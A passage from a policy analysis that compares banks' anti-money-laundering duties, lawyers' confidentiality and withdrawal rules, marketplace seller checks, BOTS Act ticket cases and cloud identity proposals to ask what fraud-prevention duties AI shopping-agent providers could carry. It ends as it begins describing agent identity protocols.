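The tax authority's criminal investigators have published more specific numbers, which FinCEN reproduces. In fiscal 2025 they searched the reports in 94% of their cases, but that doesn't show they found anything useful. They found at least one report about the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened, though some of those reports would exist anyway, because anyone who deposits a lot of cash generates them. The most informative figure is the share of new investigations that began with a report, which was 11.7%. About nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one new investigation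 in ten.

Better evidence may take a long time to gather. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the GAO found in 2022 that law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used banks' reports or whether the reports affected a case. FinCEN therefore could not tell banks which reports had been useful. Without that feedback, banks cannot train their staff or software to write better reports.

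The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people on compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act and spent about $2.4 billion. That is about $3,750 for each suspicious activity report they filed, but this figure overstates the cost of a report because the money also paid for identity checks and 5.2 million reports on cash transactions. At 11 banks that the GAO studied, direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, verifying customers' identities made up 29% of direct costs and reporting 28%. The sample is too small to represent all banks, but it suggests that identity checks would be a substantial part of the cost of a know-your-customer rule for agents.

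The authorities appear to recover very little criminal money. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the money laundered worldwide, and probably nearer 0.2%. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy had less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance cost over a hundred times what the authorities recovered. These percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but even if the true figure were ten times Pol's, criminals would keep about 99% of their money.

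Defenders reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Some criminals may avoid banks, or give up a scheme, because they expect the bank to notice, and counts of SARs and seizures leave out crimes that never happened. A report may also become useful years later, when a name in it turns up in another case. Guy Ficco, head of the tax authority's criminal investigators, said in a statement from the IRS (2026) that the data is "often the first signal that something isn't right". The investigators' figures give some support to the point about later use. Deterrence is plausible but unmeasured, so it is weak evidence that the benefits exceed the costs.

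FinCEN has clearer results from its Rapid Response Program, which works quickly with law enforcement and foreign authorities to recover money stolen in specific online frauds. Of the $362.6 million reported to it in fiscal 2025, its partners froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million of that to victims. These cases usually start with a known loss rather than a bank's suspicion. Card fraud through an agent is more like these cases than the florist's, because a thief can receive the laptop long before a 30-day deadline runs out.

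### Defensive filing

One explanation for the many unused reports is defensive filing, in which a bank reports a customer mainly to protect itself. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the florist is laundering money, and writing a SAR costs $100 in staff time. If the florist is laundering money and the bank doesn't report her, regulators have a 1 in 4 chance of finding out and fining it $50,000. The expected fine for not filing is 1/50 × 1/4 × $50,000, or $250. Filing is cheaper, even though 49 out of 50 such reports would concern honest people.

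Regulators do not fine the bank for needlessly reporting those 49, the law protects it if a customer sues, and secrecy means the customer will probably never know. Each of these rules makes sense on its own, because banks would hesitate to report real criminals if they feared lawsuits or reprisals, but together they leave the bank with little reason to avoid needless reports.

Fines for breaching these duties can be very large. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, mostly in a case against TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer. The GAO also found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from fiscal 2015 to 2018, though only a small share of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall programme.

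Banks also complain about the examiners who judge them. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a 2018 statement to the Senate Banking Committee, Baer argued on behalf of large banks that examiners do not know whether a report helped to catch anyone, so they concentrate on what they can count, such as the number of alerts and SARs. The Bank Policy Institute later called the result a "check-the-box, documentation-focused regime" (Williams, *Banks Criticize Slow Pace of AML Act Implementation*). FinCEN has since accepted part of this criticism. In a summary of its April proposal, FinCEN (2026) promises to move programmes away from a purely "check-the-box" exercise.

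It is uncertain how much filing is defensive. The volume of SARs does not settle the question, since more fraud would also produce more reports. Much of the testimony comes from banks, which would save money under looser rules. Law enforcement agencies told the GAO that they worried about losing useful information if Congress raised the reporting thresholds. FinCEN estimated that doubling both thresholds would have cut SARs by 21% and cash reports by 65% in 2018.

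Agent providers would have the same incentives on a much larger scale. If OpenAI reported one in every thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users once a year, it would file 1.2 million reports, a quarter as many as all American financial businesses file now. The duty would have to limit reporting from the start. Legislators could, for instance, require reports only when a user admits to fraud or a bank confirms it, or they could penalise providers that file carelessly.

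### What banks have that agent providers mostly lack

A bank knows a customer's legal name because it checked her documents. Most agent providers have only an email address, a phone number or a payment card, any of which may belong to someone else. If a provider reported a thief under the name on a stolen card, it would send investigators to the victim.

The bank also has seven months of her deposits and a forecast to compare them with. The provider of a general-purpose agent lacks this baseline. Even without a user's history, its software can recognise someone who tries forty cards in an hour, but it would have much more trouble recognising a single unusual purchase.

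Banks employ staff to resolve alerts, and the law requires banks to train staff, appoint a compliance officer and have independent auditors test their compliance programme. Agent providers have staff who investigate abuse, but no law sets out how many they need or what they must know about payment fraud. Without enough reviewers, a provider would have to let software decide which users to report.

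Banks answer to a supervisor that can inspect their records and order changes. No equivalent agency examines whether an AI agent provider misses fraud or accuses too many honest users. Bank supervision gives someone outside the bank access to the evidence, though the complaints about box-ticking show that it does not guarantee good judgement.

Finally, banks have a legal channel for reporting suspicions. The law specifies what to report and where to send it, and it protects banks that report. Banks can also receive information through this channel. In fiscal 2025, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN to ask financial institutions about 6,883 suspects and received 64,259 positive responses. More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism. An AI agent provider that notices twenty accounts with the same delivery address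 can call the police, but it has no comparable way to ask a bank whether the payment cards on those accounts are stolen.

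## Lawyers, confidentiality and the duty to withdraw

Unlike a bank, which promises its customers competent service, a lawyer promises to take the client's side. If the florist's cash deposits led to a criminal investigation, she would need to tell her lawyer where the money came from, even if the answer made her look guilty. She would say much less to someone who might tell the police.

Two protections encourage a client to speak freely to her lawyer. The duty of confidentiality forbids the lawyer to reveal information learned while representing her. Legal privilege lets her keep their communications out of evidence, even when they would help the other side's case. In the United States and Britain, privilege does not cover a client who consults a lawyer in order to commit a crime or fraud.

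Some clients use law firms to disguise where their money came from. The American Bar Association's *Revised Resolution* (2023) describes a client who places money in a law firm's trust account, supposedly to buy property. The deal falls through, the lawyer returns the money, and the client can say that it came from a law firm. The lawyer could prevent this by turning the client away, which makes the lawyer a gatekeeper, like a bank. But a lawyer who reported the client would disclose what clients trust lawyers to keep secret. Europe, Canada and the United States have handled this conflict differently.

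### Europe: reporting, except for legal advice

The European Community adopted its first money-laundering directive in 1991, amended it in 2001 and replaced it in 2005, as Sartori (2012) recounts in *Strasbourg judgment (6 December 2012) Michaud v. France*. The 2001 amendment extended the rules to lawyers, but only for listed kinds of work, such as buying and selling property, managing a client's money or setting up companies. In that work, lawyers must check who the client is and report suspicions. They do not have to report anything they learn while working out a client's legal position or representing the client in court, unless the client wants the advice in order to launder money.

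Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a solicitor can go to prison for failing to report a suspicion, unless the information came in privileged circumstances. A solicitor handling a house purchase may therefore have to report a buyer whose money comes from an unexplained foreign company, but need not report what the same person says when seeking advice on a tax prosecution.

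Patrick Michaud, a Paris lawyer, challenged the French version of these rules. He argued that they were too vague and made him disclose strictly confidential information, according to Strasbourg Observers (2012). France's highest administrative court rejected his claims in 2010, so he went to the European Court of Human Rights. That court began by reasoning that lawyers cannot defend people without guaranteeing them confidentiality, and that the right to a fair trial depends on the trust between lawyer and client. Its factsheet *Legal professional privilege* reproduces the passage.

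The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless upheld the duty in *Michaud v. France* (2012), for two main reasons. The duty covered only work similar to that of other professions with a duty to report, such as handling money, and excluded the defence of clients. French lawyers also sent each report to the head of their bar association, who checked that the law required it before forwarding it to the government. Because the head of the bar is a lawyer bound by the same professional rules, the court considered that sharing information with them did not breach professional secrecy.

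British solicitors have no such filter and report straight to the National Crime Agency, so their clients depend more on the exception for privileged information and on each solicitor applying it correctly.

### Canada: no reporting, and limits on searches

Canada gave up on making lawyers report. In 2003 the profession's constitutional challenge led to an order exempting lawyers from the reporting scheme, as *Solicitor Client Privilege SCC* recounts. But the government still wanted lawyers to record information about their clients. Officials could demand copies of these records and enter law offices to inspect them, according to Lexpert's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Federation of Law Societies of Canada*.

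In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that these provisions could not apply to lawyers. Woolley (2015) explains in *Lawyers' Representation, Lawyers' Regulation and Section 7 of the Charter* that they violated two sections of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The searches were unreasonable because the search powers did not protect privilege well enough. The scheme also interfered with lawyers' commitment to their clients' cause. According to a passage quoted by Mondaq, clients would reasonably think that their lawyers were "at least in part, acting on behalf of the state" when they collected information.

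Slaw's *Supreme Court Declines to Enshrine the Independence of the Bar* points out that the court gave constitutional protection only to a narrow set of professional duties, and that Parliament could write a new scheme with more safeguards. Lawyers were also still subject to the provincial law societies' own rules, which required them to identify their clients and refuse large cash payments.

Agent providers could not use either argument directly, because they have no privileged relationship with users and no professional duty of loyalty to them. But the case shows that a record-keeping duty can damage trust even when nobody has to file a report. An agent provider that had to keep every instruction for five years would hold records that investigators could later demand.

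### The United States: inquire and withdraw

American lawyers do not file suspicious activity reports. FATF criticised the United States in 2016 partly because its lawyers had no enforceable duty to check their clients. Bloomberg Law reports that the US Treasury also pressed for tougher screening of clients. In August 2023 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest association of American lawyers, responded by amending its Model Rule 1.16, which covers when a lawyer must turn down or leave a client.

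Under the amended rule, a lawyer must "inquire into and assess the facts and circumstances of each representation", at the start and as the work continues. The lawyer must decline or withdraw if the client seeks to use the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud and persists after the lawyer explains what help they cannot give.

How much a lawyer should ask depends on the risk, as it does for banks. The ABA lists factors such as who the client is, who owns a client company, how well the lawyer knows the client, and whose money passes through the trust account. Its main example is a client who usually buys local property through simple companies with a loan from a local bank. The client then asks for several layers of companies in another state, to buy property in a third, with the money going through the lawyer's trust account. The lawyer should ask more questions, even though the request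 may be lawful.

ABA *Formal Opinion 491* (2020) treats deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge and requires lawyers to inquire further when known facts establish a "high probability" that the client wants help with a crime or fraud. In August 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 513, on how to comply with the amended rule. Hoeflich (2024), in a paper titled *ABA Formal Opinion 513*, concludes that lawyers must sometimes investigate a client's activities and plans in depth.

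It is unclear how much the amendment changed. The ABA's rules bind lawyers only where a state or the District of Columbia adopts them. By March 2026 six states had made similar changes, according to the D.C. Bar Rules of Professional Conduct Review Committee's *Final Report for Public Comment* (2026). The committee proposed changing only the explanatory comments to the District's rule, because it thought lawyers already had these duties. The ABA also said it was making existing obligations explicit. If so, lawyers had the same duties when FATF found American practice inadequate, and stating them more clearly may achieve little unless someone enforces them.

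Under the amended rule, a lawyer can still have a duty to ask questions and a duty to stop helping without any duty to tell the authorities, whereas banking law combines these duties. The ABA's confidentiality rule permits but does not require lawyers to disclose some information to prevent or repair serious financial harm from a fraud that used their services. In some cases a lawyer may also need to make a "noisy withdrawal", which means announcing the withdrawal and disowning a document they prepared. This warns people who relied on the document but does not disclose the client's file.

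An agent provider could likewise require its agent to ask about a suspicious purchase and stop if the answer made fraud likely, while keeping the conversation private. If the agent had already placed an order, the provider could cancel it or tell the shop that the provider no longer vouched for it.

### How well the model fits agents

Users share secrets with agents and authorize them to act on their behalf, as clients do with lawyers. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes people discussing legal worries and health concerns with chatbots. An agent with access to someone's email can learn even more, and may also spend their money.

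Rule 1.16 works sensibly in the card example. Suppose a user writes, "Put the laptop on my mum's card." The difference in names justifies asking whether she agreed, though it does not make theft highly probable. If the user replies that their mum doesn't know, the agent should explain that it cannot use her card and offer to continue with another one. Under the ABA's comments, a lawyer likewise need not withdraw merely because a client suggests something illegal. If the user then produces a stranger's card, the agent should stop.

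A thief who claims to have permission would pass this test, at least with a single card. In the ticket example, the rule would not require the agent to withdraw where evading the purchase limit is lawful. A provider could still refuse, as the ABA lets lawyers leave a client whose plans they find repugnant.

Agent providers are less like lawyers in how well they know the client. The property buyer's new request stands out to the lawyer, who remembers the earlier ones. Agent providers lack that history, so a duty to inquire would depend mostly on what the user says during the task.

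Lawyers also risk losing their licences if they ignore warning signs. No professional body licenses agent providers or can disqualify a model, so a legislator would have to make a regulator or the courts responsible for enforcement. The French filter would also need a new institution, because a provider's employees could review reports before sending them but would lack the independence of an elected head of the bar.

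Withdrawal may also deter fewer people when an AI agent withdraws than when a lawyer does. A client whose lawyer quits has to find another, who will probably ask for documents, an explanation and a fee. Someone whose agent refuses a task can open a new account in minutes, and nobody will have warned the next provider. Withdrawal without reporting would therefore work better if providers could recognise people who return under a new name, but that requires some of the identity checks that a lighter duty is meant to avoid.

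Mistaken withdrawals can also hurt honest people. Lawyers who withdraw must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as giving notice, returning papers and refunding unearned fees. A similar rule for agents could require the provider to let users download their files and keep bookings unrelated to the suspicion. The rule should also distinguish refusing one purchase from closing an account, because a user may rely on the same agent for work, travel and medical appointments.

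Lawmakers could also limit the duty by following the European distinction between transactions and advice. A user who asks whether reselling tickets is legal resembles a client seeking advice, while one who tells the agent to buy twenty tickets is carrying out a transaction. The law could attach duties to the purchase but not to the question. In practice, both may appear in one conversation, and the question may be the best evidence of what the purchase is for.

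### Are conversations with AI privileged?

American courts have not recognised a general privilege for conversations with AI. The first ruling on the subject, by Judge Jed Rakoff in *United States v. Heppner* (2026), concerned Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

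Judge Rakoff held that prosecutors could read Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. His lawyers also had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover communications with such an agent.

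Heppner also invoked the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this too, because the lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents. Other courts have applied the doctrine more broadly. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI-assisted work of a woman representing herself in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons".

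*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) counts four civil decisions that protected such work by June 2026. In one of them, *Assini v. Hayward*, the other side had subpoenaed OpenAI for a man's entire ChatGPT account. The New York judge blocked the subpoena and found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using these tools. *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (Foley & Lardner, 2026) describes how the judge in the Texas case, *Tate*, examined the chats privately before ruling. He protected the litigant's analysis but ordered the release of pages that were not work product.

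Lee and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with *Heppner* to its different facts. Either way, these decisions would do little to help someone using an agent to commit fraud, since an instruction to buy a laptop is not preparation for a lawsuit. The lack of privilege means a court can order disclosure. It doesn't oblige a provider to search conversations and report suspicious ones to the police, which would be a much broader duty.

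### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to protect conversations with an "AI doctor or AI lawyer" as much as those with a human one (quoted in Barczentewicz, *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*). His company has an interest in the outcome. In its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of de-identified ChatGPT conversations, most of them from people with no connection to the case, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*.

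Arizona legislators considered a bill that would have made a conversation with AI privileged whenever the same conversation with a human professional would be. It passed the state House in February 2026 but stalled in a Senate committee in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, Swire considers privilege worth exploring in a narrower case, where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a lawyer or doctor. This narrower privilege would not cover most shopping agents.

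In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins opposes even a limited privilege for conversations with AI. He argues that existing privileges protect a trusting human relationship with someone who has an enforceable duty of secrecy. They also require a protected purpose, such as legal advice, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing evidence. He thinks AI lacks all of these, and that a privilege would let people hide ordinary business records by passing them through a chatbot. He would instead have legislatures limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, and have judges supervise access in emergencies.

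Robbins's argument is persuasive for current consumer products, whose providers can often read the chats and change their privacy terms. It is weaker for a future service that accepts a binding duty of secrecy, because a legislature could create that duty and punish breaches. Even then, privilege would probably not shelter fraud. The International Center for Law & Economics expects any AI privilege to need exceptions for crime and imminent threats, and asks whether it should cover records of what agents do as well as what users tell them. A legislature could, for example, protect a user's questions about debt but let courts obtain the record of a card payment.

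The center also suggests that encryption may protect users sooner than a new privilege would. A provider generally cannot hand over conversations it cannot read, although copies on the user's device remain exposed. An agent could still withdraw when conversations are encrypted. In Meta's planned confidential version of Muse, for example, the agent could ask whose card it was and decline to use it.

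## Online marketplaces, ticket bots and cloud providers

Banks and lawyers often deal with a client for years. Online marketplaces and cloud companies, like agent providers, serve millions of people they never meet, and they have narrower legal duties than banks and lawyers. For instance, a marketplace has to identify some of its sellers, but it does not have to find out why anyone is buying.

### Identifying high-volume sellers

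Shoppers on sites such as Amazon and eBay often don't know who is selling to them, which makes it easier to sell stolen or counterfeit goods. The INFORM Consumers Act, in force in the United States since June 2023, requires marketplaces to identify their larger sellers. The Federal Trade Commission and the states enforce it.

According to FTC guidance, a seller counts as "high-volume" after making at least 200 sales of new or unused goods and at least $5,000 in revenue on one marketplace within any 12-month period in the past two years. The marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank account, tax number and contact details, and ten more to verify them. If a seller doesn't supply the information within ten days of a warning, the marketplace must suspend their sales. It must also show buyers the name, address and contact details of high-volume sellers who make $20,000 or more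 a year, although people who sell only from home can keep their street address private.

The Act covers two of the five parts of a KYC duty, identifying the customer and refusing service. It requires marketplaces to give shoppers a way to report suspicious sellers to the marketplace, but it does not require marketplaces to report sellers to the authorities. Marketplaces may not use data collected solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose, unless another law requires it. A similar limit would stop agent providers from using identity documents to target advertising.

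Marketplaces that break the rules risk penalties of $50,120 per violation. The first penalty came more than two years after the Act took effect, when the parent company of the marketplace Temu agreed in September 2025 to pay $2 million, according to *The FTC's First INFORM Consumers Act Penalty* (Thrift, 2026). One settlement is too little evidence to show whether the checks reduce the sale of stolen goods.

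The Act probably does not cover a company whose agent only shops on other companies' websites. An agent provider that let shops sell through its own app and processed the payments might count as a marketplace. But it would then have to identify the shops, and a user with a stolen card would remain anonymous.

### Tracing traders without monitoring everyone

Article 30 of the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to platforms where consumers buy from traders, meaning people or companies acting for business purposes. Small platforms are exempt. The article sets no minimum number of sales, so before a trader can make a first offer, the platform must obtain the trader's name, address, phone number and email, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and any trade register number. The trader must also promise to sell only what complies with EU law.

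The platform must make its best efforts to check that these details are reliable, for example by looking them up in free official databases. If it has reason to believe a detail is wrong, it must ask her to correct it and suspend her if she doesn't. It deletes the information six months after she leaves, whereas an American bank keeps a suspicious activity report for five years.

Article 8 of the same law rules out any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search for signs of illegal activity. Article 30 is compatible with this because it requires only a limited check of the trader's identity, mostly before she starts selling. Article 8 prevents that check from becoming a duty to read all her messages and inspect every listing for counterfeits.

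Platforms still have to act on what they learn. If a customer sends a detailed notice that a listing is counterfeit, the platform can lose its protection from liability unless it removes the listing quickly. Authorities can also order a platform to act against a particular illegal listing.

A legislator could apply the same combination to AI agents by requiring providers to identify certain users but not to search their conversations. That would go further than Article 30, which does not require platforms to identify buyers. Requiring providers to monitor every customer, as banks must, would be hard to reconcile with Article 8, if that article covers agent providers. Article 8 protects services that transmit or store other people's information, and a court might decide that software that fills a cart and pays for it does something different.

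### What the BOTS Act bans

Ticket brokers have long used software and false accounts to buy more tickets than a seller allows. In 2016 Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Unfair and deceptive acts and practices relating to circumvention of ticket access*, contains two bans:

- Nobody may circumvent a security measure or other technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or the rules for ordering online.
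- Nobody may sell a ticket obtained in this way if they took part in the circumvention, were able to control it, or knew or should have known about it.

The Act does not ban resale itself. A fan who buys two tickets within the limit and sells them for five times the price does not violate it, although state law may restrict the sale. The Act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, so it does not apply to a reseller who gets round a shop's limit on trainers. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations, and the states can seek damages.

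The first ban has no exception for personal use, so a parent who invents a second customer to get eight seats for a birthday party may break the same rule as a broker. The family in the ticket example is in a stronger position because each adult has a real account and wants to attend. Their position is less certain if one parent uses all the accounts to get past a per-household limit.

### The cases against brokers

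In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, along with related companies and three executives. They allegedly used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, some under invented names and others borrowed from friends and family or bought from strangers. According to the FTC, they bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. The court's later summary of the complaint gives lower figures for that period, with more than 107,265 tickets and about $5.7 million in resale revenue.

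For one Taylor Swift concert, the brokers allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts, an average of about 5.6 per account, below the tour's limit of six. A seller checking any one account might have noticed nothing wrong, and the scheme became obvious only when someone connected the accounts.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the ticket broker Key Investment Group argued that the BOTS Act did not apply because the company did not use bots. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument in April and refused to dismiss the case. The Act applies to "any person" who circumvents a ticket issuer's controls, and the word "bot" appears only in its short title. The defendants also said that Ticketmaster condoned what they did, but the court replied that the law applies regardless of how vigorously a ticket issuer enforces its policies.

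That ruling allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true. The brokers had also sued to challenge the FTC's case. In June the judge dismissed their suit because they could raise their constitutional arguments in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*).

Another broker, Elite Events, settled FTC allegations that it employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets with false accounts, virtual card numbers and browsers that run several independent sessions at once. It allegedly used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert. The proposed order set a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the company and its owners will pay only $300,000 because they cannot afford the rest. The order also bans them from paying for tickets with a card or account in anyone else's name. This ban makes sense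 for a proven offender, but if an agent provider applied it to everyone, it would stop the student from using a parent's card.

The largest case so far began in October 2026, when the Justice Department and the FTC sued REPS & Co., a broker in San Diego. According to *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026), the agencies accuse the company of buying 18.5 million tickets for more than $1.3 billion since 2022. The company also allegedly relied on overseas workers. AI agents could make such schemes cheaper by replacing much of that labour, but the company ran this one without them.

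### The case against Ticketmaster

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, seeking to hold a platform responsible for what its customers did. The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster knew brokers were evading its purchase limits, let them resell the tickets on its site, and collected fees on the resales. In an internal email, a senior executive allegedly wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy". An internal review allegedly found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets to 2,594 events.

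The FTC also says that Ticketmaster decided against third-party identity verification in 2021 because it was "too effective". If the FTC proves this, it will be good evidence that a platform that profits from rule-breakers may reject a check that works. Ticketmaster denies wrongdoing. It says it has spent more than $1 billion fighting scalpers since 2010 and blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025.

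Live Nation argues that the FTC has turned the BOTS Act against the companies it was supposed to protect. It says that under the FTC's reading, a seller with no purchase limits would face no liability, while one that set limits could be sued whenever a broker got round them. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*, reports that the company also warned that platforms might drop their limits or close their resale sites. This warning is partly convincing, but artists often want limits, so a ticket company could not easily abandon them. The FTC also alleges that Ticketmaster knew about the brokers and sold their tickets anyway, so its case does not depend only on brokers getting round the limits.

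One of the main disputes is how specific that knowledge must be. In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), Live Nation argued that the FTC had not adequately alleged that Ticketmaster knew, or should have known, that any particular ticket on its site was bought unlawfully. If a court required knowledge about each ticket, a platform could know that a broker ran a thousand false accounts and still avoid liability for most of the tickets bought through them.

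On September 28, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case. It then moved into discovery, and Ticketmaster must hand over internal data and messages, according to Houghton (2026), in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*. In November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike ten of the company's twelve defences. The FTC wants a trial in April 2028 and Live Nation wants one in October 2028, according to Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, so a final decision is probably years away.

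### Would the BOTS Act cover an agent provider?

Suppose a reseller tells an agent to buy 40 concert tickets through ten accounts in invented names, and the agent does it. The reseller has almost certainly broken the law, but it is much less clear whether the agent provider has too.

The FTC could argue that the provider itself circumvented the limit, because its software entered the false names and placed the orders. The Maryland court gave this argument a little support when it observed that bots could cause the harm, but so could the "humans who write the code behind" them. But the court was explaining why the Act is not limited to bots. Also, the people who write a ticket bot know what it is for, while the developers of a general-purpose agent usually don't know that a user will ask it to evade a limit.

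Knowledge also affects the penalty. As the brokers in the Maryland case pointed out, the FTC can obtain civil penalties only from a company that knew its conduct was unlawful, or whose knowledge can be inferred from the circumstances. A provider that had received repeated warnings from Ticketmaster would be much more exposed to penalties than one that had received none.

The ban on selling tickets has a broader test, since it covers anyone who "should have known" how the tickets were obtained. But it applies only to people who sell tickets or offer them for sale, so it doesn't cover an agent that only buys them. If the agent listed the tickets on a resale site, the FTC could try to extend its argument against Ticketmaster to the agent's provider, although Ticketmaster differs from the provider in that it owns a resale business and earns fees from each sale.

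A House bill, the *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, would have banned the sale of software "primarily designed" to get around ticket controls. The law Congress enacted contains no such ban. Even the House ban would have done little about general-purpose agents, because they are not designed primarily for that purpose.

An agent provider is therefore probably outside the Act unless it knows what the user is doing or takes part in the resale. Congress could extend the law by banning companies from knowingly carrying out a purchase that evades a limit, but the shop would still be unable to tell that several accounts belong to one person. Riedl and Desai note that the law of agency encourages human agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the other side can decide whether to do business with them; a shop can't make that choice when a reseller uses false accounts.

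### The proposal for cloud companies

The duty proposed for cloud companies is much closer to a bank's. Hackers can rent servers under false names, use them for an attack and abandon them within hours. In January 2021 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and the department published its proposal in January 2024.

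The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", in which customers run software of their choice on rented machines. US providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the beneficial owners behind foreign companies, and make their foreign resellers do the same. To carry out a 2023 order by President Joe Biden, the department added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with the potential to help in cyberattacks. Providers with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

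Cloud companies and their trade groups objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to competitors outside the United States. A duty aimed at foreign customers also affects American ones, because a provider has to ask everyone to find out who is foreign. The hackers who matter most may be the best at avoiding the duty, since they can use a stolen American identity or rent through a front company.

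These objections are stronger against a simple check at sign-up than against the whole proposal, because the exemption would have rewarded providers for detecting abuse after sign-up. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the duty to report AI training. Trump's 2021 order on foreign customers survived, but the identity checks remained a proposal, so they provide no evidence on whether identifying cloud customers reduces abuse.

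The proposal would not have covered most shopping agents, because their users give instructions and do not install software. Coverage would have been less clear for an agent that came with its own cloud computer, on which the user could run any program.

### What should trigger a duty?

These laws attach duties to a particular event or feature, so not everyone has to be checked to a bank's standard. Each approach could be adapted for AI agents.

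| Trigger | Existing or proposed use | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | INFORM Act: 200 sales and $5,000 | Identify users who exceed a set number of shop accounts or payment cards |
| Type of customer | Digital Services Act: traders; cloud proposal: foreigners | Identify businesses but not private users |
| Type of service | Cloud proposal: rented computing infrastructure | Identify users who turn on payments or run many sessions at once |
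| Actual notice | Digital Services Act: notice of an illegal listing | Act when a bank or shop reports a specific fraud |

Legislators could not simply copy the INFORM Act's thresholds. A household that uses an agent for four $25 purchases a week makes 208 purchases and spends $5,200 in a year, enough to pass both. A thief who tests forty stolen cards with $1 purchases spends only $40. Counting cards or shop accounts would distinguish these users much better than counting purchases or dollars.

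The INFORM Act's timetable would also be too slow. A marketplace can wait weeks for a seller's documents because the seller will probably still be there, but a popular concert may sell out in minutes. An agent provider would need to pause the task when the user reached the limit, before the purchase went through. Users could still stay below the limit by dividing their purchases among several providers, much as people split cash deposits to keep a bank from reporting them.

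Customer type is the least useful trigger for identity checks meant to catch fraud. Businesses can usually identify themselves easily, but a reseller can sign up as a private fan, and a card thief has no reason to mention a business. To find the users who lied about their status, the provider would have to check everyone.

A trigger based on the type of service is easier to apply, because the provider knows which features a user has turned on. Someone who only asks for a comparison of laptops could stay anonymous, while someone who wants the agent to run ten logged-in sessions could have to prove who they are. Choosing which features trigger a check is difficult. Nearly every user of a shopping agent will want it to pay, so checking everyone who uses payments would affect almost as many honest people as a check at sign-up.

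An actual-notice rule, which resembles the one Hu proposes for people who hold others' data, interferes least with honest users because the provider only has to look into accounts that a bank or shop names. But a notice could not help the first victim if the laptop had already shipped, and the rule works only if banks and shops have somewhere to send warnings. A retailer could also abuse the system by sending many vague complaints to keep a competitor's agent off its site, so a notice should have to identify the order and give the reason for suspicion, and the user should have a chance to answer it.

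## Proving who stands behind an agent

Whichever trigger a legislator chose, the provider would need a way to establish who the user is. Shops have a related problem when an agent reaches the checkout, because they want to know whose software it is and whether a real customer sent it. Card networks and technology companies are building "know your agent" (KYA) systems for shops and banks, but these systems reveal much more about the agent than about the person using it.

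### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy wireless headphones for under $150 while she is at work. The steps below combine the signatures in Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the certification and payment tokens in Mastercard's merchant guide *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, and the mandates in Google's *Agentic Payment Protocol* (AP2). A mandate is a signed record of what the user allowed.

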